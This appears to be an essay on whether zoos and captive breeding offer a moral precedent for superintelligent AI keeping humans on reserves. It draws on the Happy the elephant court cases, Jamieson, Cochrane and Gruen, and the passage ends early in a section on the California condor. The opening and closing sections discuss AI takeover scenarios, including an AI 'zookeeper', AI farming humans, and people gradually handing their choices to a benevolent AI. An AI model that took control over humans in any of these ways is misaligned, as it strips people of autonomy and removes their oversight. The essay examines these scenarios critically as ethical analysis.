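# Zoos, captive breeding and the prospect of humans kept on reserves by AI

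## What the comparison between zoos and AI keepers claims

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines to become far more capable than people and replace them as the most powerful agents on Earth. Such machines are called AI successors. Much of the discussion about them concerns human extinction. Another worry is that people might live on, safe and well supplied, in conditions that machines control, and still lose much of what makes survival worth having. Zoos are the obvious precedent, because humans already keep other species alive this way, and philosophers and conservationists have long argued about what the animals lose.

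Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, remarked that machines might keep humans as pets, and the physicist Max Tegmark later described an AI "zookeeper". More recently, *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists a zookeeper among the possible outcomes of artificial superintelligence, in which the AI keeps some people alive and cares for them "to an extent". The same paper suggests that a superintelligence might find it easy, and moral, to set aside part of the Earth as a "zoo" or Garden of Eden where people could live happily. The AI treats people quite differently in the two passages, but in both it decides the conditions they live under.

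The worry applies even to a benevolent keeper. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and describes how people would lose control of their lives anyway. Because the AI decides better than they do, people hand over more and more choices, including what to eat, whom to date and how to vote. Their own skills decline with disuse, and institutions come to prefer the machine's decisions to theirs. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian decides for someone who cannot look after their own interests, but with the whole human race as the ward. Krook holds both that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy and that it would become illogical for people to keep deciding for themselves, and these claims are in some tension. People would more likely give up control in small steps, each of which seemed worth it.

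Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, takes a similar point from the bioethicist Nick Agar: people who live under a power they cannot comprehend are subject to its rule, even if it means them well. Agar was warning against radically enhanced humans, but Hughes thinks the warning fits machine minds better.

An AI might have no interest in keeping humans. *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*, an October 2026 article by the animal-rights group Rise for Animals, reports the view of Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that AI might take the resources humans need without any ill will, as humans do to other animals. The article also imagines AI farming humans. Humans treat some animals as pests or livestock, as well as keeping some in zoos. The zoo comparison covers only futures in which the more powerful party wants the weaker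 one to survive.

### The terms

In *Against Zoos*, the philosopher Jamieson roughly defines a zoo as a public park that displays animals, mainly for recreation or education. The European Union's *Council Directive 1999/22/EC* (1999) applies the word to permanent establishments that exhibit wild species to the public on seven or more days a year, excluding circuses and pet shops. Under both definitions, a zoo must display animals but need not do conservation work.

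Captive breeding is the managed reproduction of a confined population to keep a species from dying out and sometimes to return it to the wild. In 1962, Phoenix Zoo began breeding the Arabian oryx, an antelope that hunters had almost wiped out. It raised more than 200 oryx from nine founders, the wild-born animals from which a captive population descends. Captive-bred oryx were released in Oman in 1982.

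The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 2. Use of Terms* defines ex situ conservation as conservation outside a species' natural habitat, and in situ conservation as maintaining and restoring populations in their natural surroundings. Rangers who guard elephants against poachers work in situ. The partulid snails of French Polynesia are an ex situ case. After people introduced a predatory snail to the islands, most partulid species vanished there, but zoos and universities kept several alive in an international breeding programme.

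The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the main world list of threatened species, classifies populations as ex situ by how much humans control them rather than by where they live. Under IUCN's *Guidelines on the Use of Ex situ Management for Species Conservation* (2014), a population is ex situ when humans restrict its movements, remove it from many natural processes and manage it to some degree, for instance by controlling its food, shelter and chances to breed. A population can therefore be ex situ within its species' own range. People who stayed in their own cities while an AI controlled their movements, supplies and births would be in situ by the treaty's definition but ex situ by IUCN's.

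A reserve lies between a zoo and the wild. Its inhabitants live largely as they like, inside boundaries that someone else sets and enforces, as antelope do in a fenced national park. No sharp line separates reserves from the wild either. Hamish Currie of the South African organisation Back to Africa told the legal scholar Irus Braverman that the African wild is shrinking to ever smaller pockets, where people may have to manage the animals (Braverman 2014, *Captive for Life*).

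Four more words describe what the kept, the population living under a keeper's terms, may have or lack. Liberty is freedom from confinement and other barriers to action. A caged lion has little liberty, however healthy it is. Autonomy is the capacity to form one's own aims and direct one's life by them, and the exercise of that capacity. It is possible to have one without the other. Nobody confines an addict, but, as Krook notes, forces beyond the addict's will direct the addict's life.

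Welfare is how well a life goes for the individual living it, in health, experience and satisfied preferences. Krook uses the figure of the "happy slave" to distinguish it from autonomy. Before the American Civil War, defenders of slavery such as George Fitzhugh maintained that enslaved people were happy and that food and shelter made up for their lack of freedom. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. His testimony refutes the claim that they were happy, but it doesn't settle how to judge a keeper whose charges really are content, as a benevolent AI's would be. An objection to that keeper requires Krook's stronger claim that no reward can make up for lost autonomy.

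Flourishing means living well as the kind of being one is. A gorilla with good food, a warm enclosure and a veterinarian may have high welfare yet never forage or find its own place in a troop. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), which proposes a worldview for AI systems to hold, lists the parts of human flourishing as the exercise of free will, commitments people form for themselves, the use of their abilities and a variety of ways of life. It excludes endless entertainment and immersive virtual worlds, which it considers mere comfort. The paper's reasons depend on its unusual premise that the world may be a simulation run for a purpose, but one can accept the list without the premise.

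### From menagerie to conservation

Rulers kept the early collections of animals. Archaeologists have found a menagerie from about 3500 BCE at Hierakonpolis in Egypt, and the Romans kept animals to supply their arenas. As late as 1719, Jamieson recounts, Elector Augustus II of Dresden slaughtered his entire menagerie himself. Vienna, Madrid and Paris had public zoos before 1800, and London and Berlin opened theirs over the following decades, for recreation, education and science. Conservation became their stated mission much later, partly out of need. According to Braverman, new laws in the 1970s sharply limited what zoos could take from the wild, so they had to breed their own stock. American zoos began to manage breeding jointly, moving animals between sites to avoid inbreeding. The aim at first was a steady supply of animals for zoos. By the 1990s zoos were presenting the same programmes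 as a Noah's ark that would hold threatened species until they could return to the wild. "Ex situ" also replaced "captivity", which had bad associations. One aim of the European Union's 1999 zoo law was to strengthen the role of zoos in conserving biodiversity.

That mission makes zoos a precedent for preserving humans. A breeding programme aims to keep a kind of being in existence, whereas an elector's menagerie was a show of power. The mission's standard of success is demanding. IUCN's Red List classes a species that lives only in captivity as Extinct in the Wild, and Onnie Byers of IUCN told Braverman that conservationists call such a species "not conserved". Gant and Mair describe the contribution of captive populations to species conservation as uncertain. Zoos' priorities also do not always match the mission. In 2012 the American Association of Zoos and Aquariums put into effect a plan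 that ranked breeding programmes by whether their populations could last in zoos. The plan marked those with fewer than fifty animals, about 240 programmes, for phasing out, although many of the species were also endangered in the wild.

### How a verdict on zoos could carry over to humans

An argument by analogy starts from a source, which is familiar, and draws a conclusion about a target, which is less so. The source and the target are alike in some known respects; the source has a further feature; so the target plausibly has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who noted in 1785 that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and inferred that they might support life. Philosophers call the known similarities the positive analogy, the known differences the negative analogy,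 and the features whose counterpart is unknown the neutral analogy. For zoos and AI keepers they look roughly like this:

| | Wild animals under human keepers | Humans under AI keepers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | The keeper has far more power and sets the terms of life | The same |
| Negative analogy | The kept cannot argue with the keeper, and did not create it | Humans can argue, and built the first AI systems |
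| Neutral analogy | Many keepers care whether the species survives | Nobody knows whether an AI would |
| Proposed conclusion | A species can survive in a way that wrongs its members | So could humanity |

An argument from analogy needs relevant similarities, so counting the rows does not show whether it succeeds. Swans of the same colour resemble line segments of the same length in several formal ways, but that is no reason to think that equal lines gather in flocks. The philosopher Mary Hesse required that the similarities be causally connected to the feature in question, and that the target lack no essential property of the source. In a moral argument the connection is a reason rather than a cause, and the law supplies a good model. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill from a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, because she had had no chance to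 inspect the contents. Courts later extended the principle to a firm whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. They did not extend it to a case in which a defective crane injured a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its defects, so the reason for the first ruling was absent.

Which differences between animals and humans could stop a verdict on zoos from extending to humans kept by AI depends on why captivity is wrong, if it is. If it is wrong because it causes suffering, the objection doesn't apply to a painless reserve for humans. If it is wrong because it prevents animals from living in their natural way, extending the objection requires saying what the natural way is for humans, who have lived in deserts, monasteries and high-rise flats. If it is wrong because it restricts autonomy, the difference may count against keeping humans. Krook holds that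 animals act only on immediate desires, while humans also have desires about what to want. On that view, the case against keeping humans is stronger because they have more autonomy to lose.

The comparison can serve as a prediction or a judgement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem" is a prediction: humans could end up at the mercy of superintelligent AI as gorillas are now at the mercy of humans. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* replies that natural selection shaped rivalry in both humans and gorillas but did not shape AI. This somewhat weakens the prediction, but it doesn't affect the judgement that humans under an AI keeper would have lost something important, whatever the keeper's motives and wherever they came from. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) mostly uses the comparison to judge, taking the moral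 asymmetry between humans and animals as a model for assessing how a superintelligence might treat weaker beings. Since nobody has observed an AI keeper, the analogy supports little beyond the modest conclusion in the table.

### Six questions about a keeper

Six questions help to tell whether a keeper conserves a population in a way that respects its members or only displays and maintains them. Each of the first five has a counterpart in IUCN's guidelines.

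1. For whose sake does the keeper maintain the population? IUCN wants the main benefit of an ex situ programme to go to a population, species or ecosystem rather than to the individual. Jamieson objects that this can mean "sacrificing the lower-case gorilla for the upper-case Gorilla". The same gap could open for people. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them from extinction. A keeper could agree, and care little how any particular person lived.

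2. Was there an alternative? IUCN tells planners to weigh a programme against other measures and against doing nothing, and Jamieson argues that only important benefits available in no other way could justify captivity. For humans the question arises at two dates: when the AI sets up the reserve, and earlier, when people decide whether to build such an AI at all.

3. Is there an exit, a real possibility that the kept or their descendants will leave? IUCN asks for a time frame and for a plan for any animals that remain once a programme has met its purpose. Exit can be partial. The reintroduced population of Père David's deer grew from 120 in 1993 to more than 2,000, but in the assessment that Braverman cites the herds still lived in enclosures under management.

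4. Who controls reproduction and numbers? Zoos choose which animals breed and with whom, and use contraception and transfers to carry out the plan. They have a reason, since small closed populations soon become inbred. An AI that kept a few hundred people would have the same reason to interfere, and one that left billions alive would not.

5. What changes in the kept over generations? IUCN warns that animals may adapt to captivity. Even help in the wild can have such effects. On the Chatham Islands off New Zealand, conservationists saved the black robin from a single breeding pair, partly by pushing eggs that birds had laid on the rim of the nest back into the middle. The habit is hereditary, and more than half the birds came to have it. In humans the loss of learned skills that Krook predicts would need no genetic change and could go much faster. People who had forgotten how to run a society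 would have little use for an open gate.

6. Can the kept contest the terms? IUCN's guidelines provide for consultation with governments, experts and local communities, and naturally not with the animals. Humans could protest, bargain or refuse. Whether that would achieve anything is less clear. Krook's wards can overrule their guardian only by accepting worse results, and if Agar is right that the keeper's mind would be beyond human comprehension, people would be disputing decisions whose grounds they could not follow.

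## Happy the elephant: whether captivity wrongs an animal that is well cared for

In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation that seeks legal rights for some animals, asked a New York court to release Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo. It objected to her confinement itself and to her lack of company, but did not accuse the zoo of cruelty or of breaking any welfare law. Her case therefore raises the question of whether captivity can wrong an animal whose keepers look after it.

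### Happy's life at the zoo

Captors took Happy from the wild when she was about a year old. Experts believe she was born in Thailand in 1971, and she spent some time in a Florida petting zoo, according to Smithsonian magazine. She reached the Bronx Zoo in 1977 with another elephant, Grumpy. She gave visitors rides and took part in shows called "elephant extravaganzas". After Happy and Grumpy had spent 25 years together, the zoo housed them with two other elephants, Patty and Maxine, who attacked Grumpy and injured her so badly that the zoo euthanised her in 2002. Happy's next companion, Sammie, developed liver disease, and the zoo euthanised her too. From 2006 Happy lived alone in a one-acre enclosure, where she could see, smell and touch the neighbouring elephants over a divider.

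In 2005 researchers painted an X above Happy's eye, where she could see it only in a mirror. *Happy the Elephant recognized herself in a mirror* (Peltz, 2026) recounts that she looked at her reflection and repeatedly touched the mark with her trunk. Very few species do this, and scientists take it as a sign of self-awareness. Fox 5 NY's *Happy the elephant, famous for mirror recognition study, euthanized* reports that she was the only elephant in the study to touch the mark. The result shows that an elephant can recognise herself, but not how many elephants can.

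The zoo and the lawyers described Happy's life differently. Her keepers bathed her daily, gave her training sessions and mental stimulation, checked her blood and weight, and let her go outdoors at night. In 2019 the zoo's director, James Breheny, wrote that she was "quite content", as National Geographic reported. The Nonhuman Rights Project submitted videos in which she did only five things: dust herself, graze, stand facing the fence, swing her trunk and lift her feet, perhaps to ease pain in them. Only the first two are normal for an elephant. The group's experts wrote about elephants in general and did not assess Happy's circumstances or care. No court heard evidence to decide between the two accounts, so the claim that she was well cared for rests largely on her keepers' word.

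### What the courts decided

A writ of habeas corpus orders whoever holds a prisoner, whether the state or a private captor, to justify the detention before a judge. The Nonhuman Rights Project argued that the writ should protect Happy because she was autonomous. Its experts used that word to mean only that elephants direct their behaviour through mental processes and not just by reflex. The group wanted her moved to a sanctuary rather than set loose, so that she would have more space and perhaps the company of other elephants.

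On 14 June 2022 the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, rejected the petition by five votes to two. Writing for the majority in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, Chief Judge Janet DiFiore (2022) agreed that elephants are intelligent and deserve compassion, but held that their abilities have no bearing on the case, since the writ protects humans "because they are humans". She added that the petitioners had in effect conceded that Happy had no right to liberty by asking to move her from one lawful confinement to another. She also argued that legal rights often go with a capacity to bear duties, which humans have as a species and elephants lack. She warned that a ruling for Happy would invite petitions for farm animals, pets and laboratory animals, and that judges would have no clear standard for deciding them. Pigs and chickens, she noted, often live in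 far tighter confinement than Happy did. She said that anyone who wanted to extend the writ to animals should take the matter to the legislature.

Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting from DiFiore, replied that courts had used the writ for enslaved people, whom the law treated as property, and for wives and children, who had no legal standing of their own. The judges who freed them could also have left the matter to the legislature. Wilson did not claim that Happy was a person, and he warned against equating the suffering of animals with that of enslaved people. He asked whether an elephant's confinement could ever be so unjust that a court should examine it. He would have ordered a hearing to weigh the value of keeping Happy, to her, the zoo and society, against the value of releasing her. He thought keeping her had little value to the zoo, because it had decided in 2006 to acquire no more elephants.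 He left open whether a sanctuary would suit her better. A ruling for Happy would not mean that elephants in San Diego's 1,800-acre safari park, who have each other's company, should win a similar case.

Judge Jenny Rivera, the other dissenter, based her argument on autonomy. She argued that since humans who lack full legal rights and responsibilities can use the writ, any other autonomous being should be able to use it too, and that the majority had not explained why species should make a difference. Peltz quotes her calling Happy's captivity "an affront to a civilized society".

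Both sides had a point. DiFiore's argument from duties covers a newborn baby, who bears none, only because she applied it to the human species as a whole. A critic can fairly ask why an individual's rights should depend on what other members of her species can do. Wilson's hearing, however, would have depended heavily on the judge's values, and Rivera's "autonomy", as DiFiore complained, could cover a vast number of species. The ruling did not settle the moral question. DiFiore herself wrote that the case might prompt ethical and philosophical debate that was not for the courts to resolve.

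A second high court took the same view in January 2025. The Nonhuman Rights Project had petitioned on behalf of five elderly African elephants, Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo, at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo in Colorado. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), all six participating justices of the Colorado Supreme Court held that the state's habeas corpus statute applies to a "person" and that the word means a human being, no matter how sophisticated an animal is. Because the legislature had defined the right, they saw no need to examine the older common law that the New York dissenters had relied on, though they added that it would not have helped the elephants.

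The lower court's reasoning in Colorado is more relevant to the ethics of captivity. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss must assume that the petitioner's factual claims are true, so the trial judge accepted that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary. He still dismissed the case because the zoo had broken no legal standard. He also found that the Nonhuman Rights Project had not shown that it was better placed than the zoo to speak for the elephants, which left the zoo as their most plausible representative in a dispute over whether it should keep them.

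The New York Court of Appeals (2022) refused in December 2022 to hear Happy's case again, and she stayed at the zoo. The zoo euthanised her on 26 May 2026, aged 55, after her health declined. A post-mortem found arthritis and large tumours of the uterus. The Wildlife Conservation Society, which runs the zoo, reported in *At 55 years old, Happy was euthanized following hospice care* (2026) that she could choose between the barn and the yard in her last weeks. The society called the lawsuits frivolous. Kimba, one of the Colorado elephants, has since died at 48, according to Blyn (2026) in *Cheyenne Mountain Zoo announces death of 48-year-old African elephant*. The Nonhuman Rights Project has continued to bring cases about elephants in other states.

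Happy's death left Patty, aged 57, alone at the Bronx Zoo. In July 2026 the zoo was considering whether to move her, and its staff had visited a sanctuary in Tennessee. According to the Wildlife Conservation Society's *The Future of Patty, an Asian Elephant at WCS's Bronx Zoo* (2026), preparation would probably take a year or more, some older elephants have died after transport, and Patty has got on with some elephants and not with others. These are serious reasons for caution, but they are partly results of captivity, since an elephant who had spent her life in a herd would not need to learn to walk into a crate or adjust to strangers at 57. The society adds that the zoo could lose its accreditation if a court or legislature imposed a decision, and that the zoo's own professionals should decide.

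### Jamieson's presumption against captivity

Long before Happy's case, Jamieson had defended a presumption against captivity. In his view, only important benefits that cannot be obtained any other way could justify confining a wild animal, however well its keeper treats it. He starts from the fact that zoos mostly prevent animals from gathering their own food, developing their own social orders and behaving in ways that are natural to them, all of which need far more liberty than most zoos allow. Happy lost all three to some degree. Her loss of a social order of her own was the most obvious, because the zoo chose her companions, and one of its choices led to Grumpy's death.

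Jamieson then tries to show that nearly everyone should accept the presumption, whatever their moral theory and whether or not people have duties to animals.

If people have duties to animals, those duties must include respecting the animals' most important interests, unless a stronger duty conflicts. Most animals have a very important interest in staying in the wild and out of confinement. So, other things being equal, people should leave them in the wild.

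If instead people have no duties to animals, then either it does not matter what anyone does to an animal, which Jamieson dismisses as implausible, or people have duties to one another that concern animals. Immanuel Kant held the second view. He condemned a man who shoots his faithful dog once it is too old to serve, because the act shows something about the man's heart. By the same reasoning, someone who takes wild animals from their homes and denies them liberty for no good reason deserves to be judged harshly, so the presumption against captivity follows here too.

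The two halves of the argument support presumptions of different strength. Kant's view counts only against people who confine animals "for no good reason", and a zoo director could satisfy it with a fairly ordinary reason, such as teaching children. Jamieson wants a stronger presumption, which depends on the claim that liberty is among an animal's most important interests. He asserts this claim without arguing for it, and his critics have concentrated on it.

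Jamieson then considers the benefits that zoos claim. He quickly dismisses amusement because, although most visitors come for it, even curators rarely think it justifies captivity. On education, he cites a 1979 paper by Stephen Kellert, who found that American zoo-goers knew much less about animals than hunters, fishermen and backpackers did, and only slightly more than people with no interest in animals. They also had the usual prejudices, with 73 per cent disliking rattlesnakes and 4 per cent disliking elephants. A 1981 study of the Buffalo zoo by Edward Ludwig reported that visitors hurried past most cages and stopped mainly for baby animals or for those that were feeding, begging or making sounds. These findings are old, and Kellert's comparison does not show how much the visitors knew before they came. Independently of these findings, Jamieson argues that films and lectures could do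 most of the teaching, and that an empty cage with a notice explaining why it is empty might do it better.

Jamieson also finds research a weak justification for zoos. He argues that few zoos did any, and that scientists could study much of what interested them in the wild. He thinks studies that improve zoo conditions are worthwhile if there are zoos, but are no reason to have them. On medical research, he quotes two researchers who concluded in 1982 that humans had served as models for zoo species more often than zoo species had for humans. He values knowledge for its own sake but does not think it important enough to justify captivity. The mirror test is a good challenge to this view, because researchers learned something remarkable about elephants from Happy, and lawyers later cited the finding when they tried to free her. Jamieson could answer that the test required only a few elephants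 accustomed to people, which sanctuaries also have, and not a national system of zoos.

He treats the preservation of species as a separate justification, and finds that it supports special breeding centres more than ordinary zoos. Two further considerations decide him against zoos: captivity often harms animals in ways besides the loss of liberty, and zoos teach visitors that animals exist for human purposes. Peter Batten, a former zoo director who studied 200 American zoos in 1974, documented some of these harms, finding many neurotic and overweight animals in cramped, cold cells. Better management could remove many of them, and the best zoos have improved a good deal since, but the second objection would remain because the animals would still be enclosed, however comfortably.

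According to teaching notes on Jamieson's later essay "Zoos Revisited", he argues that without a presumption against captivity, it would not matter whether people kept animals captive, and they might as well decide by tossing a coin. Most people would object to tossing a coin, but this shows only that there is some presumption against captivity, which could be so weak that a modest benefit would outweigh it.

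The essay is more persuasive in its replies to the philosopher Michael Leahy, who defended zoos. Leahy argued that animals without language are not self-conscious, cannot choose and so have no freedom to lose. Jamieson answers that choosing does not require self-consciousness. A person can pick coffee over tea without reflecting on herself, and biologists routinely study how animals choose mates and nest sites. Leahy also argued that predators, disease and hunger restrict wild animals so severely that zoo animals, who live longer and more happily, are freer. Jamieson compares this to calling prisoners free because they get three meals a day, and says that living longer than a soldier doesn't make a prisoner free. In response to the suggestion that animals born in zoos miss nothing because they have never known anything else, he says this makes their situation sadder.

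According to the notes, Jamieson thinks the presumption against captivity still holds for animals that could not survive in the wild, but concern for their welfare outweighs it. An objection in the notes is that if welfare can outweigh the presumption for a captive-bred animal, it might also justify catching a wild one that would be healthier in a zoo. Jamieson could reply that the captive-bred animal needs care because people made it dependent, which fits his view that people owe captive animals the highest standard of treatment. This reply also suits Happy, who by 2018 could not return to the forest. The Bronx Zoo owed her the best life still available, and the real dispute was whether she would have it in the Bronx or in a sanctuary.

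### Whether animals want freedom itself

The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argues that most animals have no interest in liberty for its own sake. In his 2009 article *Do Animals Have an Interest in Liberty?*, quoted by the philosopher Lori Gruen in the National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity*, he accepts that animals have characters and make choices. But he argues that most of them "cannot frame, revise and pursue their own conceptions of the good". They do not decide what sort of life would be worth living, try it and change their minds. In his view, confinement harms them if it hurts or frustrates them, but otherwise does them no wrong. He thinks humans differ because most of them form life plans, and so have a basic interest in not having a way of life forced on them.

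This would excuse some zoos and condemn others, such as those that bore or injure their animals. Cochrane also writes only of "most" animals, and elephants are plausible exceptions. The experts in Happy's case said that elephants have long memories, insight and an understanding of death. But recognizing herself in a mirror does not show that an elephant has a view of how she wants to live. Nobody has shown that elephants have life plans in Cochrane's sense, although it is hard to think of an experiment that could.

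Browning and Veit (2021) develop a similar position in *Freedom and Animal Welfare* by asking what freedom does for animals. They distinguish freedom's intrinsic value from its instrumental value, which comes from the food, company or activity it makes possible. They also treat freedom as a matter of degree. Four of the Five Freedoms, a British framework for animal welfare, are freedoms *from* something: hunger and thirst; pain, injury and disease; discomfort; and fear and distress. The fifth is a freedom *to* behave normally. Zoos tend to be good at providing the first four and weaker at the fifth. Wild animals are less free than people imagine, and the zoo biologist Heini Hediger wrote that "the free animal does not live in freedom". Neighbours, predators and the need for water keep wild animals to small territories and regular paths.

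Some of the evidence Browning and Veit collect suggests that animals like control for its own sake. Monkeys given a light switch turned a bright light down and a dim one up, as though they valued the switching more than either level of light. Many animals will also work for food, such as by solving a feeding puzzle, when the same food is freely available. But zoos can supply switches and puzzles, and some have given elephants showers they can operate themselves. Browning and Veit think most animals probably lack the concept of freedom and so cannot desire it as such. On this view, whether captive animals are worse off than wild ones has to be measured species by species. They accept that zoos may be unable to meet the needs of great apes, elephants and whales.

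Browning and Veit's conclusion depends heavily on their definition of welfare as how an animal's life feels to the animal. They reject the rival view that welfare includes living according to one's nature. On their definition, a loss of freedom that never affects an animal's feelings cannot reduce its welfare. They quote Jamieson, who asks readers to imagine two animals with an equal quality of life, one in a zoo and one in the wild, and expects most people to prefer the life in the wild. Browning and Veit accept that people with this preference may be responding to something other than welfare. They mention dignity and respect for animals' agency as reasons for valuing freedom, but set them aside as a different subject. Their paper therefore counts against the claim that captivity must make an animal worse off, but leaves open whether captivity wrongs the animal.

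### How long elephants live in zoos

Lifespan is one of the few aspects of welfare that researchers can compare across zoos and other settings. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe, Lee and colleagues, 2008) compared female elephants in European zoos with wild African elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park and with Asian elephants that haul timber for a state company in Myanmar. It used records of more than 4,500 elephants, with zoo data from 1960 to 2005.

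| Female elephants | Median lifespan in years |
|---|---|
| African, born in European zoos | 16.9 |
| African, Amboseli, natural deaths only | 56.0 |
| African, Amboseli, including deaths caused by people | 35.9 |
| Asian, born in European zoos | 18.9 |
| Asian, born in Myanmar's timber camps | 41.7 |

African elephants in Amboseli lived about twice as long as those born in zoos, even counting the ones killed by poachers and other people.

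Bronx Zoo officials, by contrast, put the median life expectancy of Asian elephants in American zoos at about 45 years, as Peltz reports, and Happy and Patty both passed it. The two sets of figures cover different animals. Clubb and colleagues studied elephants in European zoos over a period that included much poor husbandry, and they counted calves that died in infancy. American zoos usually calculate life expectancy only for animals that survive their first year, which raises the median considerably.

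In *The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship*, Scherer, Bingaman Lackey, Clauss and colleagues (2023) found that adult Asian and African elephants in European and North American zoos had come to live longer over the period since 1910. The survival of young elephants had not clearly improved since 1960, and a herpes virus kills many Asian calves. Zoo elephants now survive better than some populations outside zoos and worse than others. This weakens the claim that zoos inevitably shorten elephants' lives, but it does not support the popular belief that zoo animals live longer because they are safe.

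The timber elephants are also captive, and they work, but they traditionally forage in the forest at night, where they can meet other elephants. Their longer lives suggest that zoo elephants may be harmed less by being owned than by the space, diet and company that zoos provide. This supports Browning and Veit's view that freedom comes in degrees and that some degrees matter more than others. It does little to defend zoos, since an urban zoo can improve its elephants' diet more easily than it can give them access to a forest.

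Survival figures could not have settled Happy's case either. She lived to 55, a good age for an elephant in the wild or in captivity, but spent her last twenty years without a companion.

### Autonomy without a life plan

Gruen thinks Cochrane's definition of autonomy is too demanding. She concedes that perhaps only humans have autonomy if it means acting on a conception of the good life. But it can also mean following one's own wants and interests instead of having someone else impose them. Many animals are autonomous in this sense. They store food, make and break alliances, deceive rivals and learn from others of their species, then adapt what they have learned. Members of the same group eat different things and prefer different companions. Each species has a typical range of behaviour, and its members choose within it, as humans do. A keeper who takes over those choices denies an animal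 something valuable even if the animal never suffers.

Gruen distinguishes having one's interests satisfied from satisfying them oneself. She holds that controlling the process is itself part of a good life, so a captive whose keeper satisfies every other interest still lacks something. She also warns against relying on contentment, because people in oppressive conditions may adjust their desires to what they can have, and their satisfaction then partly reflects their confinement. An elephant who no longer approaches others may have adjusted in the same way, or she may prefer to be alone.

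Gruen's second objection to captivity concerns dignity. She cites a visitor to the Moscow Circus who watched a bear in a frilly apron push a toy pram around the ring on its hind legs. The bear may not have been in pain, and it surely did not know that it looked ridiculous. Gruen thinks the wrong lies in distorting an animal to suit human tastes, which she calls a form of domination. In a reply to her essay, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius points out that one can condemn the performance without supposing that bears have dignity, because people who treat animals as objects of fun may come to treat them badly in other ways. She adds that some dogs seem to enjoy learning silly tricks. The objection to the bear's act also applies to Happy's rides and "extravaganzas", but much less to her later life, when keepers mostly let her behave as she wished within an acre.

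Gruen's account of autonomy explains better than Cochrane's why Happy's isolation was troubling even if she had grown used to it. Choosing whom to be with is among the most important choices an elephant makes, and Happy had very little choice of company. But Gruen's account is also open to the objection DiFiore made to Rivera's dissent, that it is too broad. If making choices within a typical range is enough for autonomy, hens and perhaps fish have it, and most farming violates it. Gruen would probably accept that. Browning and Veit's reply that a sufficiently complex enclosure lets an animal exercise this simpler autonomy every day is more awkward for her. She can answer that the keeper still decides which choices are available. That may hardly matter for a small reptile, but experts describe elephants travelling tens of kilometres a day and using 47 types of call within a large society,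 so any city zoo will leave out most of what an elephant might have chosen.

On this view, the wider the range of choices an animal makes, the more captivity wrongs it. So Jamieson's strong presumption against captivity seems right for elephants, but doubtful for animals that can do everything they naturally do in a good enclosure. The Bronx Zoo has moved in the same direction. It stopped acquiring elephants and, by its own account, put more of its resources into protecting them in the wild.

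### Life plans and the keeping of humans

Cochrane's reasons for defending some zoos would count against keeping humans captive. Since most humans form life plans, a human whose keeper met every need and prevented every pain would still have a complaint that a contented zoo animal lacks. Browning and Veit agree that freedom has a special importance for humans, although they doubt that this importance must be a matter of welfare. They discuss an episode in Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five* in which aliens display a kidnapped human couple and keep them happy by letting them manage fictitious investments on Earth. The couple enjoy their successes, but most readers still think that something has gone wrong with their lives. Cochrane's point about life plans helps explain this, because the couple are pursuing a plan that their keepers invented to occupy them.

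The reason applies however clever the keeper is. A superintelligence might find human life plans as simple as humans find an elephant's choice of where to graze, but people would still have an interest in carrying them out, just as a child has an interest in play that a philosopher finds simple. DiFiore's criterion, membership of the human species, would serve humans much worse, because an AI keeper could cite the New York ruling as a precedent for reserving liberty for its own kind. Wilson, though he dissented, remarked that humans should have greater rights than elephants "if only because we make the rules", but humans would no longer make the rules under an AI keeper.

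Cochrane's criterion protects only those who can form life plans. Infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot, so a keeper who applied it strictly would owe them only comfort. Gruen avoids part of this problem by defining a captive as a normally functioning adult under another's control, since people who cannot look after themselves depend on others in any case. But the problem would grow if a keeper raised people so that they never learned to question how they lived. By Cochrane's test, their captivity would become less objectionable as their capacity to form life plans shrank. To condemn that keeper, one has to add that it is wrong to stunt this capacity. Gruen's suspicion of desires that captives have adapted to their conditions lends some support to this claim.

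Cochrane's reason also applies less strongly to a reserve than to a cage. He defends the freedom to pursue one's own plans, and a boundary interferes only with plans that cross it. A person might farm, raise children and argue about politics inside a territory the size of France, but could not explore the world or live without a keeper. In his comment on Gruen's essay, Stephan Blatti suggests that people count as captives only if someone confines them and freedom is a real possibility. Both conditions would hold on a reserve whose keeper could open the gates.

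Finally, another interest can outweigh even a fundamental one. Cochrane's reason shows that keeping humans would need a much stronger justification than keeping most animals, and neither amusement nor research would be nearly strong enough. A keeper might offer a better justification, that humans would die out without the enclosure and so could have no plans at all.

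## The California condor: whether captivity is better than extinction

In the 1980s biologists caught every wild California condor and put them in two zoos. They defended this as a rescue because they expected the species to die out otherwise and planned to release its descendants. Many conservationists fought the plan, and some said they would rather see the condor die out in the wild.

### The decline and the last capture

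The condor is a black vulture with a wingspan of up to nine and a half feet. At the end of the last ice age it ranged from British Columbia to Mexico and from Florida to New York, as Alagona (2004) recounts in *Biography of a "Feathered Pig"*. It lost much of its food when North America's giant mammals died out. In the nineteenth century cattle ranching supplied new carcasses, but condors also ate animals that hunters had shot with lead and carcasses that shepherds had laced with strychnine to kill bears and coyotes. By 1900 probably fewer than 200 condors survived.

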